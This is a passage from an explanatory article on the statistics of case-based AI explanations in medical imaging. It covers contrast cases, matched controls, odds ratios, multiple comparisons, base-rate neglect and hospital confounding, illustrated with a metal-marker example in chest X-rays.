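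Beyth-Marom also asked 273 volunteers to choose among five interpretations of "a strong relationship" between two things. Only about one in eight chose the correct one. When the two things were a symptom and a disease, about a third chose a narrow interpretation, for example that many animals had both. When they were an animal's skin colour and the temperature of its territory, fewer than 6% did. Beyth-Marom's explanation is that people notice light skin as readily as dark skin, but notice the absence of a symptom less than its presence. An X-ray without a metal marker is easy to overlook in the same way.

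### Contrast cases

A simple way to begin filling the empty cells is to add a contrast case, which computer scientists also call a nearest unlike neighbour. The program checks the training cases from nearest to farthest and stops at the first one with a different outcome.

If the contrast case also shows the marker, it belongs in cell b, and the clinician learns that the marker can occur without pneumonia. If it doesn't show the marker, it belongs in cell d. The marker is then one of many differences between this patient and those who had pneumonia, along with age, posture and exposure. A single contrast case adds only one count to the table, so it can more easily give the clinician a reason to question the marker than establish whether its link to pneumonia is real.

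Showing several cases of each kind gives a fairer comparison. If the display shows the five nearest patients who had pneumonia and the five nearest who did not, the clinician can count how many in each group have the marker. But the clinician can no longer use the display to estimate the new patient's risk, because half of the patients shown will always have had pneumonia.

Adding a similar case with the opposite outcome can make an explanation less convincing. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson) asked 89 people, most of them with a background in science or technology, to rate explanations from a program that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit. Some explanations showed only the most similar drinker from earlier cases. Others also showed the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit, and participants found these less convincing and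 trusted the program less.

Lower trust is not necessarily a drawback, because Gates and colleagues chose the cases so that about half of the program's predictions were wrong, and did not tell participants which ones. The experiment measured only ratings, so it did not test whether contrast cases helped people spot the wrong predictions. Gates and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, which found that contrast cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the program's recommendation was wrong, as a clinician who suspects a shortcut would.

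### Cases nearer the decision boundary

Another option is to show a patient who had the same outcome but was a less clear-cut case. The program picks a training case that lies between the new patient and the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes from one outcome to another.

For example, a program might recommend hospital admission for a child with bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. The most similar child in the archive may have been just as ill, but a child with slightly milder symptoms whom doctors also admitted supports the recommendation better. If that child needed to be in hospital, the new patient presumably does too. Doyle and colleagues tested cases of this kind in three areas. People preferred them to the most similar case for bronchiolitis, but not for the alcohol limit or for a third task, an online clinic. Doyle and colleagues suggested that bronchiolitis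 is more complex, so it is harder to see whether each symptom counts for or against admission.

These cases can support a decision about one patient, but they don't help establish a correlation, because the child with milder symptoms had the same outcome and so b and d stay empty. The argument also requires the clinician to know which values of a feature are milder, and nobody knows that for a feature whose meaning is in doubt, such as the metal marker.

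### Sets matched on age, sex or site

The nearest patient without pneumonia may be much older than the new patient or come from another hospital, and either difference could explain why only one of the images has a marker. A program can avoid this by choosing patients with and without the disease who share an age group, sex or hospital.

Epidemiologists do the same in case-control studies. They recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), and compare how often each group has some feature. The researchers decide how many of each to include, so the study cannot reveal how common the disease is. If they drew 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without from the two-hospital archive, about 74 and 42 of them would have the marker. Pneumonia would then appear to affect 64% of patients with the marker (74 of 116), when the true figure is 37%. Epidemiologists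 therefore use the odds ratio, which does not depend on how many patients of each kind they include:

odds ratio = (a × d) / (b × c)

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The odds ratio is (370 × 870) / (630 × 130), or 3.9, in the full archive and (74 × 58) / (42 × 26), also 3.9, in the sample. A display with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients has the same limitation as a case-control study, and the odds ratio is the appropriate measure for it too.

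To rule out the hospital as an explanation, researchers can pair each case with a control from the same hospital. They then count only the pairs in which one patient has the marker and the other doesn't, because the remaining pairs contain no difference to compare. The odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the patient with pneumonia has the marker, divided by the number in which only the other patient does. On average, 100 pairs from the two-hospital archive would look like this:

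| | Only the patient with pneumonia has the marker | Only the patient without pneumonia has the marker | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired at random | 43 | 11 | 3.9 |
| Paired within a hospital | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |

The association disappears when patients are paired within a hospital, which shows that the hospital was its source. Showing matched cases can therefore reveal a spurious correlation that unmatched cases would appear to confirm. But this works only if the archive records the hospital and someone thinks to match on it. Matching on age and sex would not have helped in this example. It also takes more than a handful of pairs, because only 18 of the 100 pairs within a hospital differ in the marker.

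Matching also has drawbacks. Researchers can no longer study the effect of anything they have matched on, and each additional factor leaves fewer suitable controls. They can also match on too much, which epidemiologists call overmatching. If a study of smoking and lung cancer matched people on stained fingers, most smokers would be compared with other smokers, and smoking would seem much less harmful than it is.

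### Matching on an embedding

A contrast case chosen by its embedding is also a kind of matched control, but it is matched on hundreds of numbers, and nobody chose what they represent. A reader of a case-control study can look up the matching factors and check whether the hospital is among them, but a clinician has no such list for a contrast case, and the network may have encoded the hospital strongly, weakly or not at all.

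Overmatching is also likely. If the pneumonia model relies on the metal marker, the nearest patient without pneumonia will usually have the marker whenever the new patient does. This makes the informative pairs, in which only one patient has the marker, rare. A clinician who sees the marker in both images may mistakenly conclude that it doesn't affect the prediction. Showing the model's prediction for the contrast case would help. If the model wrongly predicted pneumonia for that patient too, the clinician would know to look for what the two images share.

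The controls are unusual too. An embedding normally captures signs of the disease as well as irrelevant features, so the nearest patient without pneumonia will tend to have lungs that look as if they have it. The patient might have fluid in the lungs from heart failure, or the label might be wrong. Such a case is useful for considering other diagnoses, but it is not typical of patients without pneumonia, and the marker may be more or less common among such cases than among all patients without pneumonia.

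A program could reduce some of these problems by limiting the search to patients of the same sex and age group at the same hospital, then ranking them by how similar their embeddings are. This would control for factors that the archive records, but it would not prevent overmatching on the marker. To prevent that, the program would need to use an embedding that ignores the marker or search for images without it.

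### Three experiments with doctors

Three studies tested different comparisons on doctors. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) showed them examples of both possible diagnoses. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) showed only examples of the diagnosis the AI had predicted. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed cases the AI had classified correctly alongside cases it had got wrong.

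| Task | Participants | Cases shown | What the experiment measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find vertebral fractures on 18 X-rays | 16 orthopaedists | Two that agree with the doctor's first opinion and one that disagrees | Diagnostic accuracy and confidence |
| Diagnose 12 chest X-rays | 69 physicians | Four with the diagnosis predicted by the AI | Diagnostic accuracy and confidence |
| Judge an AI that detects pneumothorax | 7 radiology residents and 1 medical student | One correct and one incorrect example of each AI answer | Prediction of the AI's answers, and willingness to certify it |

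None of the experiments tested whether participants could detect a spurious feature.

#### Examples for each possible diagnosis

In the study by Cabitza and colleagues, the orthopaedists first gave their own diagnosis. A program then retrieved three cases by cosine similarity, and the doctors gave a final answer. Cabitza and colleagues call this a pro-hoc explanation, because the cases take the place of a prediction instead of justifying one.

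Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% over 288 diagnoses, but the change was not statistically significant. The doctors changed only 16 answers, 11 from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that confirming such a small improvement would take about 6,000 decisions. No comparison group reconsidered the X-rays without seeing any cases, so some of the 11 corrections may have come just from taking a second look.

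When the doctors' confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. This is a concern because two of the three cases agreed with the doctor's first opinion by design. A doctor who had given the opposite answer would also have seen two cases that agreed with it, so the majority gives no information about the correct diagnosis, though it may feel like support. The residents found the cases more useful than the specialists did, but none of the six residents became more accurate, while six of the ten specialists did.

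The single most similar case can also be misleading. One patient in the study had no fracture, but the most similar case in the archive did, which could have prompted an unnecessary second scan. Another patient had a fracture that is hard to see on an X-ray, and the most similar cases came from patients without fractures.

#### Two-factor retrieval

Solomon and colleagues tested a one-sided display. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from 14 possible answers. They had no help with three of the X-rays. For the other nine, they saw the AI's diagnosis alone, with a heat map, or with four images in which other physicians had recognised the same diagnosis. Solomon and colleagues call the last of these two-factor retrieval, because the AI has to retrieve suitable images and the physician has to see that they resemble the new one. Solomon and colleagues chose the X-rays so that the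 AI was wrong on a third of them.

| Support | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues describe the four examples as giving the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but this figure covers only the X-rays that the AI diagnosed correctly. Weighting the results for correct and incorrect AI diagnoses by their share of the images gives about 55% with the examples and 52% with the AI's diagnosis alone. Even the five-point difference when the AI was right is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence intervals are 57% to 81% with the examples and 51% to 76% without them.

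The examples made no difference when the AI was wrong, as the two-by-two table would suggest. If the AI wrongly predicts fluid around the lung, the physician sees four patients who had fluid and none with the correct diagnosis. But physicians working without the AI also had trouble with the images it got wrong, so the experiment is a weak test of whether one-sided examples help people catch errors.

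#### Bayesian Teaching

Folke and colleagues asked a different question, whether examples help doctors understand the AI itself. They chose the examples by a method called Bayesian Teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson and looks for the examples from which a learner would be most likely to infer the AI's answer:

P(D | Θ) = P(Θ | D) × P(D) / Σ [P(Θ | D′) × P(D′)]

D is a candidate set of examples and Θ is the AI's answer for the new X-ray. P(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who has seen only D would give the same answer, P(D) is any initial preference for that set, and the sum is over all candidate sets. Suppose there is no initial preference between two candidate sets, and a learner would give the AI's answer with probability 0.9 after seeing one and 0.3 after seeing the other. The method would choose the more helpful set with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

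The learner in these calculations was a copy of the AI. Its final step, which turns scores for individual pixels into a yes-or-no answer, was trained on only four examples. Folke and colleagues sampled 10,000 sets of four and picked one that led the copy to the AI's answer with near certainty. A set that works for this copy may not be the best one for a radiologist, who knows far more and learns differently.

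Each set contained a true positive, a true negative, a false positive and a false negative. These four also form a two-by-two table, but with the AI's answer in place of the feature. A doctor can see from the two false cases what the AI's mistakes look like. For example, a false positive that shows a chest tube but no collapsed lung would be a good reason to suspect that the AI relies on the tube. Because every set has exactly one case in each cell, a doctor can't tell from it how common each kind of mistake is.

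After studying the examples and heat maps, participants correctly predicted the AI's answer for six of eight X-rays on average. Their predictions correlated with the AI's answers even after controlling for their own diagnoses, a necessary check because people tend to assume that an AI will agree with them. But this part of the experiment had no condition without examples, so the result does not show how much the examples contributed.

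In the other part, participants decided whether they would certify the AI for images like the one they were shown. They certified it for 72% of the X-rays it had classified correctly and 39% of those it had got wrong. They always saw heat maps but saw the four examples only half of the time. The examples made no reliable difference, although eight participants are too few to rule one out. When participants certified the AI despite a wrong answer, they usually said they agreed with its diagnosis, so they had made the same mistake.

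Some participants refused to certify the AI even though its answer was correct. A few wrote that it had done badly on certain kinds of patient, such as those with previous lung surgery. Noticing a pattern like this may help a doctor find a shortcut, but Folke and colleagues had not planted one in the images, so they had no known answer to check these suspicions against.

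## How often retrieved cases agree by chance

When a display contains only a few cases, some irrelevant features will appear in all of them by chance. A feature here is anything present or absent in a patient's image or record, such as a pacemaker, a raised arm or a metal marker. In the two-hospital example, 1,000 of the 2,000 X-rays show the marker, so its base rate is 50%. If a program picked five of these X-rays at random, all five would show the marker 3.1% of the time.

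### The binomial formula

Suppose a program draws k cases at random and each has the feature with probability p. The probability that exactly r of them have it is:

P(r) = [k! / (r! × (k − r)!)] × pʳ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʳ

The part in square brackets counts the ways to choose which r of the k cases have the feature. There are five ways for exactly four cases out of five to have it, but only one way for all five to have it, so the probability that all five have it is p⁵. With a base rate of 50%, that is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

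| Base rate | All five cases have the feature | At least four of five do | Expected number shared by all five, among 200 such features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.002 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 18.8% | 6.3 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 52.8% | 34 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 91.9% | 118 |

A rare feature that all five cases share is therefore much better evidence than a common one. The same applies to outcomes. In the two-hospital archive, 25% of patients had pneumonia, so five patients chosen at random would include at least four with it only 1.6% of the time. In an archive where 80% of patients had pneumonia, this would happen 74% of the time.

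### Comparing similar cases with contrast cases

Adding five contrast cases makes a coincidence less likely. If an irrelevant feature appears in half of all cases, the probability that all five similar cases have it and none of the five contrast cases do is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The opposite split is equally likely, so a perfect split in either direction has a probability of about 0.2%.

Unlike this calculation, Fisher's exact test does not require the base rate, because it takes the total number of cases with the feature as given and counts the ways to divide them between the similar and contrast cases. Suppose all five similar cases and two of the five contrast cases show the marker. There are 120 ways to choose which seven of the ten cases have it. In ten of these, all five similar cases have the marker, and in another ten, all five contrast cases do. The two-sided p-value, which is the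 probability of a split at least this uneven if the marker is unrelated to the grouping, is (10 + 10) / 120, or 0.17.

| Similar cases with the feature | Contrast cases with the feature | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.52 |

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, a five-to-two split among retrieved cases is weak evidence, although it may look convincing on a screen.

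The marker is correlated with pneumonia in this archive, appearing in 74% of images with pneumonia and 42% of the rest. But in a random sample of five images from each group, it would most often appear in about four with pneumonia and two without, and the difference would be statistically significant only about 9% of the time.

### Multiple comparisons

The calculations so far assume that the clinician chose one feature before seeing the cases. In practice, a clinician looks at the cases first and notices whatever they have in common. If an X-ray has 200 irrelevant features, each with a base rate of 50%, about six of them will appear in all of five random cases. With five similar and five contrast cases, an average of about 0.4 features will split the groups perfectly by chance, appearing in every case of one group and none of the other. If the features are independent of one another, roughly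 one display in three will contain at least one perfect split.

A perfect split is also much more likely to come from an irrelevant feature than from the marker. If cases are drawn at random from each group, the marker has a 1.5% chance of appearing in all five patients with pneumonia and none of the others. On average, 0.2 of the 200 irrelevant features would split the cases in the same direction, about 13 times the marker's expected 0.015.

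People find patterns in random examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in a language model. For comparison, they mixed in 29 sets of ten random sentences, without the two annotators knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and only one did in another 38%. Some of these patterns may have reflected topics common in the source texts, which is also a base-rate problem.

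Patterns appeared in 80% of the non-random sets, far more often than in the random ones, but they could also mislead. One neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs when they came from a question-and-answer website, and about historical events with dates when they came from Wikipedia. A radiologist who uses cases from one hospital's archive to infer what a model has learned could be misled in the same way.

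In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they analysed the scans with standard software, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. Some of the model's internal activity still correlated (p < 0.05) with whether a film review was positive.

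#### Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 200 features, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00025. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the features are related.

No split between five similar and five contrast cases can meet this threshold. Even a perfect split has a p-value of 0.008, about 32 times the threshold. The smallest display that could meet it has eight cases of each kind, and the split would have to be perfect.

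#### False discovery rate

Researchers who are looking for leads may accept some false alarms if most of their findings are real. They can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among everything they report. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, they sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / m) × q

where i is the position in the list and q is the acceptable rate. They then report that feature and all those above it. Suppose that four of 200 features have p-values of 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0020 and the rest are above 0.05. With q at 5%, the first four limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001. The method reports three features, while the Bonferroni correction would report only the first.

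The method doesn't solve the problem of a small display, however. With five cases of each kind, at least 32 of the 200 features would have to separate the two kinds perfectly before it reported any of them.

### The largest correlation expected from noise

The same problem affects studies with many more patients. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how strong the best correlation will be when none of the candidate features has anything to do with the outcome. Let R be the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, among m unrelated features in n patients. For large samples and independent features, the probability that

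n × R² − 2 ln m + ln(ln m) ≤ t

approaches exp(−e^(−t/2) / √π). This probability is one half when t is −0.41, which gives the typical value of R:

R ≈ √[(2 ln m − ln(ln m) − 0.41) / n]

With 200 irrelevant features and 100 patients, R is typically about 0.29, and it exceeds 0.37 about one time in twenty. The marker's correlation with pneumonia in the two-hospital archive is 0.28 on the same scale, so in a sample of 100 patients it would be hard to distinguish from the most strongly correlated irrelevant feature. In all 2,000 patients, the largest correlation from noise falls to about 0.07, well below the marker's.

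Combining features makes chance correlations much stronger. Fan and colleagues examined gene activity data from 90 people, with one gene as the outcome and 47,292 measurements as possible predictors. A standard selection method chose 25 of these, which together predicted the outcome with a correlation of 0.92, but this is no better than chance. With 23 predictors, for example, the correlation was 0.91, while the best 23 predictors of pure noise would typically reach 0.99. The largest selection that beat chance had three predictors, with a correlation of 0.70 against a chance limit of 0.69.

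A clinician who explains the retrieved cases by a combination of shared features, such as "elderly patients with a marker and a dark image", is also choosing from very many possible explanations.

### Selection by the embedding

The program selects cases using an embedding, so the retrieved cases are not a random sample. If the embedding comes from the diagnostic model, training has placed cases with similar outcomes near each other. Any feature correlated with the outcome in the training data will therefore be over-represented among the retrieved cases, even if the model doesn't use it.

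Suppose the model ignores the metal marker completely, and a new patient's five neighbours are in effect random patients with pneumonia. Each neighbour has a 74% chance of showing the marker. All five will show it 22% of the time, seven times as often as five random images from the whole archive would. A radiologist could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model relies on the marker.

Real classifiers can come close to this example. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which a trained classifier's embeddings tend to gather around the average for each class by the end of training. The closer a model comes to this state, the less useful its distances are for telling which patients with pneumonia are most alike.

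The effect can also distort the neighbours of unfamiliar images. *CrossTransformers* (2020) reports a test with images from categories that were not in the training data. In 55.3% of searches, two or more of the nearest neighbours came from the same training category, and so were wrong. Only 34.1% of searches found any image from the right category. The embedding had given too much weight to features that the new image shared with one familiar category. A patient with a disease that the model has never seen might likewise get a consistent but wrong set of neighbours.

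Contrast cases aren't a fair comparison either, because the program matches them to the new patient using the same embedding. Fisher's test assumes that both groups were chosen independently of the feature, so its p-value here can be too high or too low.

#### Rare diseases

The nearest neighbours also depend on how many cases of each kind the archive contains, because a larger group is more likely to include a close match. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) measured this in chest X-rays with 11 networks and 12 findings, such as a collapsed lung. For each X-ray that showed a finding, it compared two averages: the X-ray's similarity to the five nearest X-rays with the finding, and its similarity to the five nearest without it.

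In a search of all the available images, the X-rays without the finding were closer in 73% to 93% of cases, depending on the network, and the figure was higher for rarer findings. In a search of equal numbers of images with and without the finding, the figure fell to between 28% and 46%. Shuffling the labels removed any relation between the findings and the images. The median was then 99.6% for the full search and 49.8% for the equal-sized one.

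For a rare disease, a contrast case may be closer than any case with the same diagnosis simply because the archive holds many more patients without the disease. A clinician who sees both distances could wrongly take this as evidence against the diagnosis.

### Repeated images of one patient

The binomial formula also assumes the cases are independent, but two images of the same patient are not. Suppose three of five retrieved images come from one patient and two from another. A pacemaker or an old fracture will usually appear in every image of a patient or in none. If its base rate is 50%, it will appear in all five images 25% of the time instead of 3.1%, because there are only two independent cases.

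Scans made up of many slices are especially prone to this, because neighbouring slices look alike. *Sketch-based Medical Image Retrieval* (2023) avoided counting one abnormality several times by keeping only the slice of each scan where the tumour looked largest.

Microscope slides have a similar problem. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites a study by Bussola and colleagues in which a model's measured performance was up to 41 percentage points too high because pieces of the same patient's slides appeared in both the training and test data. A search tool can just as easily match images by features peculiar to one patient.

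The effect may be smaller in chest X-rays. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues excluded other images of the same patient, their figures changed by at most 4.1 percentage points. But those figures are averages over thousands of searches, and one patient's images can still dominate the results of a single search. Limiting the results to one image per patient avoids this.

### Testing a pattern in the cases that suggested it

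If a radiologist notices that five similar cases share a marker and then runs Fisher's test on those same cases, the result is misleading. The radiologist chose the marker because it looked unusual in these cases, so the marker is bound to look unusual in the test. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping.

A simulation in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* shows how large the error can be. The researchers generated 20,000 random features for 160 imaginary people and split the people into two groups that did not differ. When they used all 160 people, including the test cases, to select the features that differed most between the groups, a classifier built on those features appeared to be 91% accurate on the test cases. When they selected the features from the training cases alone, accuracy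 was between 45% and 56%, as expected by chance.

Using the same data twice is not always wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the general rule against it and quotes a narrower version by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who say that the problem arises when the test result is not independent of how the data were selected. Suppose a program retrieves patients by their X-rays, and a researcher has already decided to test a gene variant that has no visible effect on an X-ray and no link to the outcome. The test is fair because the retrieval does not favour patients with the variant. It would not be fair to test the same images for a metal marker that the researcher first noticed in them.

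New cases solve the problem only if the researcher chooses them properly. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) generated pure noise, used an algorithm to sort it into groups, and tested whether the groups differed. The ordinary test reported far too many differences. They then formed the groups in one half of the data and assigned each case in the other half to the group of its nearest neighbours. This did not help, because it sorted the new cases by the same measurements used in the test.

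A researcher would repeat this mistake by checking the marker in five new neighbours retrieved with the same embedding. If the embedding groups images by the marker, the new neighbours will share it too. The new cases should instead be a random sample of patients with and without pneumonia.

Gao and colleagues also developed a test that corrects for the grouping. It considers only data sets in which the algorithm would have produced the same groups, and calculates how often those groups would differ by at least as much as observed. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) describes related corrections for another common algorithm, k-means. Each correction depends on exactly how the algorithm forms its groups, so a set of nearest neighbours would need its own correction.

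### How many cases are enough

The number of cases needed to detect a difference follows from the uncertainty in the two observed rates. Let p₁ be the share of patients with pneumonia who have the marker, p₂ the share of those without pneumonia, and n the number of randomly chosen patients in each group. The standard error of the observed difference is:

SE = √{[p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / n}

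A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that the test should detect a real difference 80% of the time. For this, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × SE and solving for n gives:

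n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the marker, this is 7.84 × (0.192 + 0.244) / 0.102, or 34 patients per group after rounding up. If the researcher tests 200 features with a Bonferroni correction, 3.66 replaces 1.96 and the number needed rises to 87 per group. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and requires several more patients in each group.

| Features tested | Patients per group to tell 74% from 42% | Patients per group to tell 55% from 45% |
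|---|---|---|
| 1, named in advance | 34 | about 390 |
| 6 | 52 | about 600 |
| 200 | 87 | about 1,000 |

Testing 200 features takes only about two and a half times as many patients as testing one. The size of the difference matters much more, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Establishing even a difference as large as the marker's would require showing more patients than a clinician can take in at a glance.

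### Base-rate neglect

Clinicians could allow for some of these problems if they knew and used the base rates, but many find this difficult. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). One question described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. The typical respondent thought a person with a positive result had a 95% chance of having the disease. The correct answer is 2%, because among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones.

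Puzzles like this may exaggerate the problem. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* notes that researchers still disagree about when people neglect base rates, and that most experiments have used questions that resemble algebra problems. But Morgan and colleagues also described ordinary patients. For a woman with a cough, fever and shortness of breath, the median estimate of the probability of pneumonia before an X-ray was 80%, while the evidence suggested 25% to 42%. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, the median estimate for breast cancer was 5%, while the evidence suggested 0.2% to 0.3%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports that 414 doctors gave a median estimate of 10% for breast cancer, when the evidence indicated 0.2%.

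In these examples, clinicians started with the wrong base rate rather than ignoring one they had been given. Morgan and colleagues likewise attribute most of the error to estimates made before the test. This suggests that showing clinicians the correct base rate could help.

The mix of cases that an AI presents can also shift how common people think a disease is. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people without medical training to diagnose imaginary patients in Europe with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and told them that dengue was very rare there. Advice from a version of the AI trained on far too many dengue cases doubled the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from a balanced version. Over time, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice.

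Before receiving advice, participants chose dengue about 0.6 times as often as a cold. Von Felten and colleagues conclude from this that participants initially took dengue's rarity into account, but the rate is still far too high for a disease with only a handful of locally acquired cases. An archive with an unusually large number of rare diseases might similarly lead clinicians to choose those diseases too often, though this experiment did not involve retrieved cases or doctors.

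### Checking a display against chance

The simplest safeguard is to show the base rates beside the cases. For the metal marker, the display could read "5 of 5 similar cases; 74 of every 100 patients with pneumonia; 42 of every 100 without". Counts of people are a good format because they show how one group fits inside another, and *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes general agreement that people reason better when they can see this. Von Felten and colleagues suggest icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with some coloured in.

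The figure for patients with the same outcome is more useful. Five out of five looks surprising compared with the whole archive, where half of the images show the marker, but it is unremarkable compared with other patients who had pneumonia. The probability would fall just below 5% if all ten of ten neighbours showed the marker, and meeting the threshold for 200 features would require 28 out of 28.

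Archives rarely record details such as metal markers, so someone would have to count the images that contain them. A random sample of 50 images is enough to estimate a base rate of 50% to within about 14 percentage points.

Another check is to compare the retrieved cases with random ones. A program could show a radiologist the five neighbours and several sets of five random patients with the same outcome, without revealing which set is which. If the random sets seem to have equally striking patterns, the pattern in the neighbours could easily be due to chance.

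A permutation test does the same with numbers. A program takes a random sample of patients with and without pneumonia, shuffles the outcomes among them, finds the feature that now differs most between the two groups, and records the size of that difference. It repeats this 1,000 times. A real difference should exceed at least 95% of the recorded ones. This corrects for the number of features and accounts for features that tend to occur together, for which the Bonferroni correction is too strict.

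Researchers can test whether the neighbours reflect anything the model learned by repeating the search with an untrained network. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did this with small images of tissue. Even with random weights, the network placed tumour images closer to other tumour images than to healthy ones 88% of the time, compared with 94% to 97% for the specialised pathology networks. Neighbours that share a diagnosis are therefore weak evidence of learning when the two kinds of tissue already look different. Chance-level neighbours also don't prove that the embeddings lack information about a disease. For glaucoma, the neighbours were typically no better than chance, yet simple classifiers using the same embeddings could still detect the disease to some extent.

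The strongest check is to test the pattern in held-out cases, which played no part in suggesting it. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) explains that if the two sets of data are independent, a researcher can use one to choose a hypothesis and the other to test it in the ordinary way, as if the hypothesis had been fixed in advance. A radiologist who noticed only the marker would need 34 randomly chosen held-out patients with pneumonia and 34 without, while one who wanted to test six suspicious features would need 52 of each.

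The marker would probably pass this test if the held-out patients came from the same two hospitals, because its correlation with pneumonia there is due to the hospitals rather than chance.

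## Why more cases do not remove a bias in the data

Collecting more cases tends to remove a chance correlation, but not the metal marker's correlation with pneumonia. Each new batch of X-rays from the same two hospitals will tend to show more pneumonia among patients with the marker (37%) than among those without it (13%).

Suppose a researcher draws random samples of increasing size, in each of which half the patients have the marker, and each sample shows the pooled difference of 24 percentage points.

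| Patients in the sample | 95% confidence interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −12 to 60 points | 0.20 |
| 100 | 8 to 40 points | 0.004 |
| 500 | 17 to 31 points | below 0.000001 |
| 2,000 | 20 to 28 points | below 0.000001 |

As cases are added, the interval narrows around 24 points, even though the difference within each hospital is zero. The researcher would be unsure whether the marker matters after seeing 20 patients, but almost certain that it does after seeing 2,000.

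Adding data can also make a model worse. *When More is Less* (2023) compared models trained on chest X-rays from one hospital with models trained on X-rays from two, using four public collections and nine findings. In 43% of the comparisons, adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients. The added data introduced a correlation between hospital and disease that the model could use.

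### Splitting the cases by hospital

Stratification means splitting the cases into groups that share a possible confounder and making the comparison within each group. For the marker, it gives these figures:

| | Pneumonia among patients with the marker | Pneumonia among patients without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 of 900 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Hospital B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
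| Both | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

The pooled rates differ because they are averages of the same two hospital rates with different weights. Nine in ten patients with the marker come from hospital A, so their rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%, or 37%. One in ten patients without the marker comes from hospital A, so their rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10%, or 13%.

Pooling can even reverse a correlation, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose pneumonia affected 38% of patients with the marker and 58% of those without it at hospital A, and 5% and 11% at hospital B. Pneumonia would then be less common among patients with the marker at both hospitals, but more than twice as common among them in the pooled data, at 35% against 16%.

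Researchers usually want one figure for the whole archive. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the hospitals' two-by-two tables without mixing their patients:

odds ratio = Σ (a × d / n) / Σ (b × c / n)

Here a, b, c and d are the four counts at one hospital, n is the number of patients there, and Σ means summing over the hospitals. In the original example, hospital A adds 21.6 to each sum and hospital B adds 8.1, so the odds ratio is 1.0, compared with 3.9 in the pooled archive.

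A display usually contains too few retrieved cases for a clinician to compare those with the marker to those without it. At hospital A, 90% of X-rays show the marker, so five chosen at random would all show it 59% of the time, leaving the clinician with no unmarked X-rays for comparison.

Like matching, stratification works only if someone has recorded the confounder and thinks to use it, no matter how many cases there are. The records also have to be accurate. If the archive listed the wrong hospital for one patient in ten, splitting by the recorded hospital would still leave a difference of about 15 points.

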